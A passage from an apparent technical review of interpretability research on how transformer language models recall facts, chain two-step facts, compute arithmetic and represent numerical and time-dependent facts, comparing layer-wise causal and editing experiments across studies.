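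Names with misleading forms would test this account. "General Motors" looks plural, but American English normally treats it as singular, so a model must have learned something about the name to prefer "is". If the early MLP site reflects retrieval, it should be stronger for "General Motors is" than for "The motors are", even though both require agreement. A trace would need to measure the logit difference between "is" and "are", using prompts with some words between the subject and the verb.

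The heads that matter most for agreement can change during training, which complicates comparisons based on location alone. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues found that Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when its accuracy was 99.0%. At that point two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Accuracy at the end of training was 94.8%, so the model had come to rely on different heads without getting better at the task. They also examined ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M with different random starting points. In each, the three most important heads were not the same at step 2,000 and at the end. A modest difference in depth between grammar and facts could therefore reflect how a particular model developed rather than what the two kinds of knowledge require.

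## Where is the second fact retrieved in a two-step question?

To complete "The capital of the birth country of Pablo Picasso is", a model can first recall that Picasso was born in Spain and then that Spain's capital is Madrid. Researchers call Spain the bridge entity because it is the answer to the first step and the subject of the second. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that a model completing "The capital of Spain is" looks up the capital at the last token of "Spain", but the two-step prompt doesn't contain that token.

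The order of the steps also constrains their depth. A model can't look up Spain's capital until one of its states represents Spain. If the lower and middle layers recall Picasso's birth country, as they recall other single facts, the lookup of the capital has to happen in higher layers. Each layer has its own weights, so those higher layers would need their own copy of the fact that Madrid is Spain's capital.

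Most of the evidence places the second lookup in later layers than the first, at the last token of the prompt. It is less clear whether MLP modules or attention perform it, and the model may reach some correct answers without a second lookup.

### Removing Spain from the last token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, tested the 28-layer GPT-J on two-step prompts from MQuAKE, a collection of multi-step questions, and kept only the prompts it completed correctly. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into next-token probabilities as if it were the top layer's output. At the last token, the bridge entity, which links the two facts, was most prominent in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. In one-step prompts that named the subject directly, such as "The capital of Spain is",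 the subject had no clear peak before the answer.

To test whether the bridge entity influences the answer, they removed it from the state *h* at the last token. They looked for the change Δ that gives "Spain" the lowest logit in the vocabulary while disturbing the other logits as little as possible:

$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert W_U(h+\Delta) - s^*\rVert^2$$

Here *W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix that converts states into logits, and *s*\* is the list of desired logits. Removing the bridge entity in layers 17 to 19 made the correct answer less likely. Removing a randomly chosen, unrelated token in the same way, as a control, had no notable effect in any layer. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses information about Spain at the last token.

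Zhang and colleagues then removed the bridge entity from the output of one MLP module at a time, again at the last token. Removing it from a module in layers 17 to 21 lowered the probability of the answer, while the control had a negligible effect. They conclude that the second fact comes from deeper MLP layers.

The MLP result is much weaker evidence than the first one, because they read the probability of "Madrid" from the edited MLP output itself and not from the end of the network. No computation takes place between the edit and the measurement. If the edit subtracts *c* times the output vector for "Spain", the logit of "Madrid" changes by

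$$-c\; w_{\mathrm{Spain}} \cdot w_{\mathrm{Madrid}}$$

Related words tend to have similar output vectors, so the logit would probably fall whether or not the module had used Spain to find Madrid. A random token has no such similarity, so the control doesn't address the problem. (The appendix describes a correction that keeps the answer's probability fixed at the edited state, but it would make the MLP effect close to zero by construction, which is presumably why the study didn't use it here.) A more informative test would be to remove Spain from the module's input and check whether Madrid disappears from its output.

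### The depth of each step

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the bridge entity and the answer in six models. They used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the state represents. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable in correctly answered prompts. In the Picasso example, "at the name" means the last token of "Picasso".

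| Model (layers) | Bridge at the name | Bridge at the last token | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity appears at the name several layers before the answer appears at the last token. Biran and colleagues infer that the lower layers resolve the first step at the name, attention in the middle layers carries the result to the last token, and higher layers resolve the second step there.

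The middle column fits this sequence less well. In three of the LLaMA models, the bridge entity becomes readable at the last token later, on average, than the answer does. These averages cover different prompts, since the bridge entity was readable at the last token in only 34% to 75% of cases. But the answer may sometimes reach the last token without the bridge entity arriving first. In the Picasso prompt, "capital" and "birth country" both come before the name, so a model could complete both steps at "Picasso".

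If the second step starts late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this on prompts that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. They copied one token's state from a higher layer into a lower layer at the same token and let the computation continue, which gave the model another chance to use the lower layers. For 32% to 66% of these prompts, depending on the model and token, at least one such copy produced the right answer.

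That range depends on choosing the best layers for each prompt, so it overstates what any fixed rule would repair. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a higher and a lower layer. If each pair had an independent 1-in-500 chance of giving the right answer, 63% of prompts would count as repaired. The attempts are far from independent, and in LLaMA 2 13B the successful ones clustered in particular layers, which chance wouldn't explain. Still, a comparison with states copied from unrelated prompts would show how much of the success depends on the bridge entity.

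Direct evidence that wrong answers come from a late first step is mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at the name at layer 11.9 for wrong answers and layer 8.9 for right ones. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers than for right ones.

*Back Attention* (2025) supports the idea that the lower layers can help with the second step. Changing the network so that lower layers can read states from higher ones improved accuracy in four pretrained models. However, the paper explains the failures differently, tracing many of them to conflicting candidate answers in a late extraction stage.

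### How often both steps occur

This route exists, but models may not always use it. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two steps separately in three sizes of LLaMA-2, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types.

For the first step, they replaced a description unrelated to the bridge entity with one that refers to it, and checked whether the entity's name became more probable under the logit lens. In our example, "the birth country of Albert Einstein" would become "the birth country of Pablo Picasso", and "Spain" should become more probable at the end of that phrase. At the best layer, the name became more probable for 71% of prompts in the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

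For the second step, they pushed the state at the end of the description slightly in the direction that makes "Spain" more probable. They then checked whether the model's predictions for the two-step prompt became more like those for "The capital of Spain is". If *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> are the two sets of predictions and *H* is the cross-entropy between them, the measure of similarity is

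$$C = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2,p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1,p_2)$$

The similarity increased for 64% of prompts in the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model. Larger models were therefore better at the first step but not at the second.

Both tests succeeded for 46% of prompts in the 7B model, compared with 25% expected by chance. But the individual success rates were 71% and 64%, so we would expect both tests to succeed for about 45% of prompts if their results were independent. The tests also record only the direction of each change, so they can't show how much of the answer depends on this route.

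The averages combine types of question with very different results. For prompts asking for the national anthem of the country led by a named president, both tests succeeded in up to 82% of cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that the route exists but that its use depends heavily on the type of question.

Their results are less useful for locating the first step. In LLaMA-2 7B, the increase in the bridge entity's probability was most common at layer 31, the top layer, while Patchscopes could decode the entity at layer 9 on average. The logit lens detects information in the form the model uses for output, and a state can represent Spain long before it takes that form.

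### Attention or MLP modules?

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, reached a different conclusion about which component matters most. They ran LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B on two-step prompts that the models got wrong, and on the corresponding single-step prompts. They replaced one attention or MLP output in the two-step run with its counterpart from the single-step run. Replacing attention outputs at the last token in layers 18 and 19 increased the probability of the right answer the most.

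This result doesn't show that attention performs the second lookup. In "The capital of Spain is", MLP modules may already have retrieved "Madrid" at the token "Spain". Attention then carries the answer to the last token, according to the three-step account of single-fact recall. The attention output copied into the two-step run could therefore already contain "Madrid". The experiment also replaced one module at a time, which could miss an effect spread over several MLP layers.

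A follow-up experiment suggests that the copied output contains more than the answer. Li and colleagues changed the attention weights so that the two-step prompt would produce the copied output by itself. One edit used a prompt about the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. Before the edit, the model answered that Dupin's creator, Edgar Allan Poe, died in Paris. Afterward, it correctly answered Baltimore. An edit that supplied only a nationality should not have had this effect, so the copied output probably contained information about Poe.

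Biran and colleagues' results favor MLP modules, but at a later stage. In all six models, the model's answer ranked first more often in MLP outputs at the last token than in attention outputs. In LLaMA 2 7B this happened at about layer 25, although the answer was already readable by layer 16. These MLP modules may be preparing the answer for output, as those near the top of the model seem to do for verb forms.

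The three parts of the original hypothesis therefore fare differently:

| Part | Single fact | Second fact of a two-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | Last subject token | Mainly the last prompt token |
| Depth in GPT-J | Layers 3 to 8 | Layers 17 to 21 |
| Component | MLP modules | MLP modules, attention or both |

The evidence is strongest for the difference in position and weakest for the role of MLP modules. No experiment here restored MLP outputs after adding noise, so the depths in the table come from different methods. Those depths still differ by much more than the few layers that single-fact peaks shift with wording.

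### Newer models

The delay also appears in Gemma-3-4B-it, a more recent model. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a tool for reading and changing hidden states and tests it on the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Texas" was readable at "Dallas" from about layer 6 but at the last token only from layer 23, and "Austin" followed at layer 26. Replacing Texas with California in the hidden state at "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento". The same replacement at the last token failed, so an entity can be readable there even when changing it doesn't change the answer.

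Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested by which layer the bridge entity has to be available. Shi ran the sentence "This is about Spain" through a model, saved the state at "Spain", and inserted it at the end of a description such as "the birth country of Pablo Picasso". In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, doing this in the lower and lower-middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the prompt named the entity. Inserting the state in late layers didn't help, so the second step has to start reading the entity by the middle of the network.

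*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) used gradient-based scores to identify three groups of influential layers in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large on two-step questions. MLP modules dominated layers 0 to 10 and formed a separate cluster around layers 17 to 22, while attention and MLP modules both scored highly in layers 29 to 35. The middle group is consistent with a lookup of the second fact, but the paper's only interpretation is that it possibly reflects the combination of facts.

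The order becomes less regular with more than two steps. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. For two-step questions, the bridge entity appeared at the subject before the answer appeared at the last token, as in Biran and colleagues' study. But for four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer appeared on average at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower MLP layers recall many possible facts at once, and that attention in higher layers selects among them.

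The answer could also be readable early because the model is guessing. When a question ends by asking for an official language, "English" is a good guess before the model has identified any country. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that early recall can act like an intuition about the answer. Their result shows that a readable answer doesn't prove the model has completed the earlier steps. This also weakens the evidence from reading the model's internal states in two-step questions. Replacing Texas with California is a stronger test because it changes the answer.

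The recent models in these studies are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters. In Biran and colleagues' study, the bridge entity appeared a third of the way up the 70B model's layers, later than in the smaller models, so larger models don't necessarily resolve the first step earlier relative to their depth.

### Edits to the shallower copy

If the second step uses higher layers, changing a fact only in the lower layers should have little effect on it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET, a method that rewrites MLP weights, in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. Suppose an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is" uses the edited fact in its first step. "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" uses it in the second, as the Picasso prompt does. The table gives accuracy on about 300 questions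 of each type:

| Position of the edited fact | Original answer before editing | New answer after editing |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 50.6% | 64.3% |
| Second step | 41.7% | 2.9% |

For sentence-completion prompts, accuracy after editing was 43.4% and 4.6%, a difference too large to be due to chance. On a larger collection of questions with two to four steps, edits that affected the later steps changed little. The model gave the old answer 44.3% of the time before the edits and 41.9% afterward.

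*CaKE* (2025), which proposes another editing method, also attributes such failures to the bridge entity appearing only after the edited layers have run. This accounts for the failures, but it doesn't show that the higher MLP layers contain a second copy of "Madrid".

Zhang and colleagues next tried a second round of edits with two-step prompts, which they applied at the last token in layers 16 to 20. They also tested each part of this change separately:

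| Edits | Multi-step accuracy | Single-fact success |
|---|---|---|
| PMET alone | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| PMET plus two-step prompts in shallow layers | 15.1% | 99.6% |
| PMET plus single-step prompts in deeper layers | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| PMET plus two-step prompts in deeper layers | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Two-step prompts in deeper layers only | 23.1% | 66.6% |

Changing only the prompts or only the depth made little difference, but changing both nearly doubled accuracy. This is consistent with the model looking up the second fact in deeper layers, starting from a different state than the one at the word "Spain". The last row complicates the idea that the model stores two separate copies of the fact, because editing only the deeper layers also changed most answers to single-step prompts. Those layers probably influence the output in both cases, whether or not they hold a copy of the fact.

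*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) proposes writing the same fact into several layers between the 5th and the 20th, so that a copy is available at whichever layer the model retrieves it from.

Fine-tuning produces the opposite pattern. Shi found that models fine-tuned on a new fact answered 81% to 89% of questions correctly when that fact came last, but only about 30% when another step had to follow. After fine-tuning, the state at the description was no closer to the new bridge entity than before. Replacing only that state with a correct representation raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from at most 28% to about 55%, so the model could still perform the next step.

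The two results fit the delay well, since shallow MLP edits change what the first step passes on, while fine-tuning mainly changes the model's final output. Fine-tuning's high scores could also come from overgeneralization. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 42% of previously correct answers about other subjects of the same relation stayed correct after fine-tuning. A model that has learned to output "Hartford" whenever a prompt asks for a capital would pass the Picasso question without retrieving any fact.

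### Direct links between the person and the capital

A model might also answer "Madrid" without first retrieving "Spain", because it associates Picasso with the city, where he studied and where *Guernica* hangs. This shortcut would give the right answer here, but Li and colleagues describe a case where it fails. When they asked LLaMA-2-7B for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, it answered "Italy" instead of "England". They classified 12% of the 200 two-step examples they examined as errors of this kind.

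Shortcuts could also explain the failed edits. If GPT-J links Picasso directly to Madrid, changing Spain's capital in any layer may not change the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes research that attributes such failures to neurons linking the first entity to the last. But shortcuts alone don't easily explain the asymmetry in the PMET results. If the model links a person directly to a capital, editing the person's birth country should also fail to change the answer, yet edits to the first step usually worked. Those edits may have disrupted the shortcut as well, since they change the MLP outputs at the person's name.

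Biran and colleagues tried to exclude shortcuts by dropping any question the model still answered correctly when the prompt lacked the starting entity or the first relation. For the Picasso prompt, the shortened versions would be "The capital of the birth country is" and "The capital of Pablo Picasso is". The filter removed 10% to 14% of their questions. It catches only shortcuts strong enough to produce the answer from an odd, incomplete prompt, so weaker ones probably remain.

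Changing the bridge entity is a better check. A direct link between Dallas and Austin can't explain why Gemma answered "Sacramento" after the state represented at "Dallas" was changed from Texas to California. Zhang and colleagues' removal of the bridge entity in GPT-J also shows that at least some answers depend on it. Repeating the PMET test only on questions where removing "Spain" eliminates "Madrid" would separate the two explanations. If edits to the capital still failed on these questions, shortcuts could not be the main reason for the failures.

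## Do arithmetic and numerical facts follow the factual pattern?

A language model can compute a number, as in "5 plus 7 is", copy one stated earlier in the prompt, such as how many apples Paul has, or recall one from training, such as the year Karl Popper was born. Only recall closely resembles the task in the original traces, where the model must retrieve an encyclopedic fact about a named subject.

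Arithmetic clearly departs from the factual pattern. In GPT-J, the MLP modules that produce the result of a simple sum act at the last token of the prompt, around layer 20 of 28, rather than at a subject token in lower layers. Copying a number from the prompt depends much less on those modules. For numerical facts, experiments on hidden states suggest that recall happens at the end of the subject's name, at roughly the usual depth for facts, but nobody seems to have cleanly tested the role of MLP modules separately from that of attention.

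### Pairs of sums

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used the same method to study arithmetic, copying and factual recall. For arithmetic, they ran a model on two questions that differed only in their operands, such as "What is the sum of 11 and 17?" and "What is the sum of 5 and 7?". They saved the output of one MLP or attention module at one token in the first run, inserted it at the same point in the second run, and measured how much the model's prediction shifted from the second answer toward the first.

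If *r* is the answer to the first question (28) and *r*′ the answer to the second (12), the indirect effect of a module *z* is

$$IE(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_z^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P_z^*(r')}{P_z^*(r')}\right]$$

*P* is the probability in the second run before the replacement, and *P*\* is the probability after it. Unlike Meng and colleagues, Stolfo and colleagues replaced one module at a time, used a second real prompt instead of noise, and measured relative changes in the probabilities of two answers.

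These choices affect what counts as a large effect. A replacement that raises the probability of 28 from 1% to 10% and leaves 12 at 60% has an indirect effect of 4.5. A replacement that leaves 28 at 1% but lowers 12 from 60% to 6% also scores 4.5, although it only makes the original answer less likely. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis with differences in log probability and found the same sites.

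The study examined GPT-J in most detail and checked the results in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. The questions covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each operation had six wordings, with 50 pairs of prompts per wording. Two solved examples came before each question. GPT-J answered 67.8% of the questions correctly.

### Operands and results

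In GPT-J, the modules with large effects were the first-layer MLP at each operand and, at the last token, attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20. The effect at the operands is unsurprising, since the first MLP layer helps to represent whatever word is there. This effect also probably comes mostly from making the original answer less likely, because replacing 5 with 11 while leaving 7 in place turns the question into 11 plus 7, which gives neither of the two measured answers.

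Stolfo and colleagues distinguished modules that carry the result from those that carry the operands by using pairs of questions with different operands but the same result, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18. A module that carries only the result should have little effect on these pairs, because its output is right for both questions. The effect of the MLP modules at layers 19 and 20 fell sharply, while the effect of attention across layers changed little and still peaked at layer 13. Attention therefore seems to bring the operands to the last token, where MLP modules turn them into a result.

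To compare models and tasks, they calculated the relative importance of the MLP modules in the upper half of the network at the last token. If *M*\* is this group and *M* is the set of all MLP modules at all tokens, the measure is

$$RI(M^*) = \frac{\sum_{m \in M^*}\log(IE(m)+1)}{\sum_{m \in M}\log(IE(m)+1)}$$

| Model | Results differ | Results are the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
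| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Goat | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |

The pattern is the same in every row, so it doesn't depend on digits or on one model. The architecture doesn't require it either. In "The sum of 25 and 7 is", the state at "7" can already depend on the operation and both operands, so GPT-J could compute the result there, but it apparently does so at the last token. The layers involved are close to layers 17 to 21, where Zhang, Li and colleagues placed the second lookup of a two-step question in the same model. In both tasks, the model has to gather information at the last token before it can produce the answer.

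The evidence from three-operand questions is less clear. Pythia 2.8B answered only 0.9% of them correctly, and its late MLP modules had a relative importance of 13.5% for pairs of questions with different results. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 39.7% and the modules' importance to 24.7%, but their importance also rose from 6.7% to 13.6% for pairs with the same result. Importance therefore rose in both conditions, and the ratio between the conditions stayed near two, compared with about nine for GPT-J on two-operand questions.

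### Copying and facts under the same measure

Stolfo and colleagues then gave GPT-J prompts of the form "Paul has 4 apples and 9 pencils. How many pencils does Paul have?", which require copying a number but no calculation. They tested facts using six relations from LAMA, a collection of knowledge-base statements, with 100 pairs of subjects per relation.

| Task in GPT-J | Main MLP effects | Relative importance of late MLP modules | Accuracy |
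|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | First layer at the operands; around layer 20 at the last token | 40.2% | 67.8% |
| Copying | The item named in the question; weaker in layers 14–20 at the last token | 8.7% | 86.7% |
| Recalling facts | Lower layers at the subject | 4.2% | 65.0% |

This is the most direct comparison of different kinds of task under one method. Every task used the same model, single-module replacement, effect formula and group of late modules, and each paired prompts that differed in one respect. The tasks varied in the wording and length of their prompts and in which part of the prompt changed.

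The type of answer also differed between the arithmetic and factual tasks. The six factual relations cover capitals (in both directions), places of birth and death, native languages, and class membership, so none has a numerical answer. The gap between 40.2% and 4.2% could therefore reflect the difference between computing and recalling, or between numbers and words. The copying task helps separate these explanations because its answers are also numbers, yet the late MLP modules matter little in it. A numerical answer alone therefore doesn't make those modules important.

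The measure may also exaggerate the gap for facts, because names often span several tokens, which can spread an effect over more modules. One module with an indirect effect of 99 adds log 100, or 4.6, to the denominator. Three modules with effects of 33 each have the same total effect but add 10.6. Longer names can hardly explain the whole gap, though, because the rest of the network would have to count about fifteen times as much for facts as for arithmetic, relative to the late modules.

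The comparison supports the factual pattern's token position more than its depth. The low figure for facts shows that MLP modules near the output contribute little, but the important ones could be in the first layer or the middle layers. Zhang and Nanda found only a weak middle-layer peak, or none, when they restored single MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, so replacing single modules is poorly suited to finding the original peak.

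Stolfo and colleagues also checked whether the tasks rely on the same parts of a late module, the layer 19 MLP. They ranked the 4,096 entries of its output by their effect on each task and compared the top 400. Two random rankings would share 9.8% of these.

| Tasks compared | Overlap in the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with digits and with number words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and copying | 22–23% |
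| Arithmetic and facts | 9–10% |

The 50% overlap suggests that the module processes "2" and "two" similarly. Copying overlaps with arithmetic more than chance would predict, perhaps because the answers in both tasks were numbers from 1 to 20. The chance-level overlap with facts is harder to interpret. If late MLP modules have little effect on facts, the ranking of their entries may be mostly noise, and a noisy ranking would overlap with any other at the chance rate.

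### Arithmetic in newer models

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found the same order of steps in newer models. In Llama 3 8B, attention brings the operands of a three-digit sum to the last token at layers 15 and 16, about halfway up the network. In the 70B version, this happens at layer 39 of 80. They then looked for the MLP neurons that produce each digit of the result.

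For each neuron, they grouped additions by the pair of digits in one place. The additions 347 + 231 and 217 + 651, for example, both have 7 and 1 in the units. They scored how well the neuron's activation distinguishes these groups:

$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2}$$

Here *n*<sub>c</sub>, μ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>c</sub>² are the size, mean and variance of group *c*, and μ is the overall mean. A neuron with a high units score responds mainly to the units digits.

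Baeumel and colleagues then replaced the activations of these neurons with values from another sum. The correct answer to 347 + 231 is 578, and the answer to 261 + 512 is 773. Replacing the units neurons should give 573, which has the first two digits of one answer and the last digit of the other. The table shows how often the replacement changed the intended digit of the model's answer and no other:

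| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are somewhat optimistic because they use the score threshold that worked best in each case. Still, a disruption that merely damaged the answer would rarely produce exactly the predicted mixture of digits. Arithmetic is localized here by depth and token position, but it involves a large part of the MLP modules there. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons make up an average of 60.3% of each module in the layers studied.

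Intermediate results seem to appear in similar places. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.2 3B, the intermediate result of a longer calculation became the top-ranked token in 63.6% of 4,401 prompts, at layers 16 to 27. It reached the top rank only after an MLP module, never directly after attention. But the layer at which a number becomes readable varies widely between models. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the state after the MLP module ranked a number first only in the last layer, 44, although attention outputs had strongly favored numbers as early as layer 9. These readings are weaker evidence of where a model computes a result than the replacement experiments are.

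Models also differ in how they represent a computed number. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) found a region in the upper layers that influences the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions that encode numbers as repeating patterns (the last digit, for example, repeats every ten numbers) accounted for 84% of the region's measured effect. In Gemma 4 12B, the 11 directions that best fit such patterns accounted for 23%.

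### Moving a birth year along a direction

The best evidence on recalled numbers comes from experiments that edit hidden states. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked models for properties such as birth years, populations and elevations. They took the hidden state at the last token of each entity's name, about 30% of the way up the network, and looked for directions along which it varied with the model's answer. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions together predicted 91% of the variance in birth years, but at most 43% of the variance in elevations could be predicted.

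A number can be readable from a state without influencing the answer, so they also moved the states along single directions:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

Llama 2 13B correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. As the step size α along the direction *u* increased, the answer moved through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012, and negative steps lowered it to 1880. Across 100 people who weren't in the fitting data, step size and the birth year the model gave had an average rank correlation of 0.84.

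Predicted populations changed less smoothly. The first small step changed the model's answer for Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 10 million, and later steps took it to 7.5 billion, about the population of the Earth. The directions also weren't specific to one property. Moving a state along a birth-year direction shifted death years too, with a correlation of 0.68. Some correlation is expected, since people rarely live past 100. But in Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others, which suggests that some directions represent "larger" or "smaller" in general.

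Heinzerling and Inui chose where to edit by testing different layers and tokens with birth years in Llama 2 7B. Edits worked best at the last token of the name and the token after it, between 20% and 40% of the way through the model (roughly layers 6 to 13 of 32). This search comes closest to locating where a model recalls a number, and its result fits the early site for encyclopedic facts. But they call the search cursory, and it measures only whether the year moves in the right direction, not how far, so a correlation of 0.99 can come from small changes.

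Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a similar depth in the same model with a different test. They used prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" and exchanged one component of the state at the end of the name between two people:

$$\Delta a = (v^\top a_{\mathrm{source}} - v^\top a_{\mathrm{base}})\,v$$

The vector *v* is the direction under test, and *a* is each person's state. If *v* carries the birth year, the exchange should make someone born in the 1920s seem to have been born in the source person's decade. The exchange worked best at layer 8. With the best direction, the mean squared error fell from 13.7 to 6.4, which reduced the typical error from about 3.7 decades to 2.5. A single direction therefore controls a good part of the answer, but far from all of it.

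The study also gives a reason to distrust readings without interventions. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues exchanged the direction that best predicted birth years in the data used to fit it, and the exchange had no effect. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) predicts birth years and populations from the states at every layer of two Llama models, but such predictions can't show which layers the answer depends on.

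An ordinary fact becomes editable at about the same depth in Llama 2 7B. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) swapped parts of the model's internal state at the end of a city's name, and from layer 8 onward this could change which country the model assigned to the city reasonably often. Their dataset also includes birth years and coordinates, but the layer profile they discuss is for countries. The agreement is suggestive, though one study reports the best layer and the other reports the layer where the effect becomes strong.

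All of these experiments change hidden states, so they can't separate the effects of MLP modules from those of attention. They show where a model can use a year, but the year may already have been in the hidden states for several layers.

### Numbers that span several tokens

Causal tracing tracks the probability of one token, but a number may span several tokens. GPT-J has a single token for every number from 1 to 300, so Stolfo and colleagues used only numbers in that range. The LLaMA tokenizer splits every number into digits, so for those models they used only problems with one-digit answers.

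Birth years don't allow this. In a model that writes one digit at a time, the probability of "1902" is

$$P(1)\,P(9 \mid 1)\,P(0 \mid 19)\,P(2 \mid 190)$$

Suppose these four probabilities are 0.95, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in the clean run, and 0.9, 0.8, 0.12 and 0.1 after noise is added to the name. The probability of the full year falls from 17.1% to 0.9%, while the probability of the first digit falls by only five percentage points. A trace of the first digit would mostly measure the model's tendency to start years with 1. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues started the answer with "19", so they tested a digit that depends more on the person. *Beyond the Readout* instead counts an intervention as successful only if the model generates the whole target number.

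Tokenization can change what a model has to compute at the end of the prompt. Llama 3 has to produce a three-digit result as one token, but Gemma 2 needs only the first digit at that point. Baeumel and colleagues found that Gemma 2 has many neurons for the hundreds digit at that position, a smaller group for the tens digit in a few layers, and none for the units digit. A trace of Gemma 2 at that position would miss most of the calculation.

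The last digit of a number in the prompt may not play the same role as the last token of a name. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), replacing the state at the last digit of 5678 with the corresponding state from 9999 made Mistral-7B calculate with 5679. The replacement state contained information about the full value 9999, but the model used only the last digit.

### Why arithmetic can't stand in for recall

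*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) comes closest to a causal trace of numerical answers by layer and component. It traced attention and MLP modules in Llama 3.1 8B on numerical questions that came with an irrelevant number. For both components, the subject of the question mattered more than the irrelevant number. This is consistent with a lookup at the subject, but the setup is a poor test of recall because the model may adjust its answer toward the irrelevant number. Two other papers study years in the prompt, but not as recalled answers. The year is a condition on a fact in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, and it affects the tense of a verb in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*.

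The arithmetic results can't replace the missing trace, because a model can work out 25 plus 7 from the prompt but has to use the name to retrieve the year that completes "Karl Popper was born in". The copying results and the edits at the end of the name both suggest that recalled numbers are more likely to follow the factual pattern than the arithmetic one. Which component is responsible is still a guess, because MLP modules could supply the year at the name, or attention could gather it from parts of the name.

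GPT-J would be a good model for settling this, since its traces for facts and arithmetic already exist. A researcher could trace the birth year and birth city of the same people, using the prompts "was born in the year 19" and "was born in the city of", with the same noise on the names and the same restoration windows. If the model recalls both in the same way, the MLP effect at the name should peak in similar layers. An additional MLP peak near layer 20 at the last token for years, but not for cities, would suggest that recalled numbers share a later step with arithmetic.

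## Where does a model use the date in a time-dependent fact?

"Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several correct completions. With "In 2010" in front, the answer is Real Madrid, and with "In 2020" it is Juventus. The subject and relation alone don't determine the object, so a fact like this has four parts (subject, relation, object and time). The year is part of the prompt here, whereas it is the answer when a prompt asks when someone was born.

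The original traces used undated prompts, although many of the relations can change over time. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) selected 6,219 CounterFact records (28% of the total) with relations such as a person's employer or a country's head of state.

If the year comes before the name, a model could look up "Ronaldo in 2020" at the name. It could also retrieve several of his clubs there and use the year to choose among them at the end of the prompt. The evidence suggests that models do some of both. The early site at the name is still present, and MLP modules in the upper layers at the last token help use the year to produce the answer.

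### Attention heads that respond to dates

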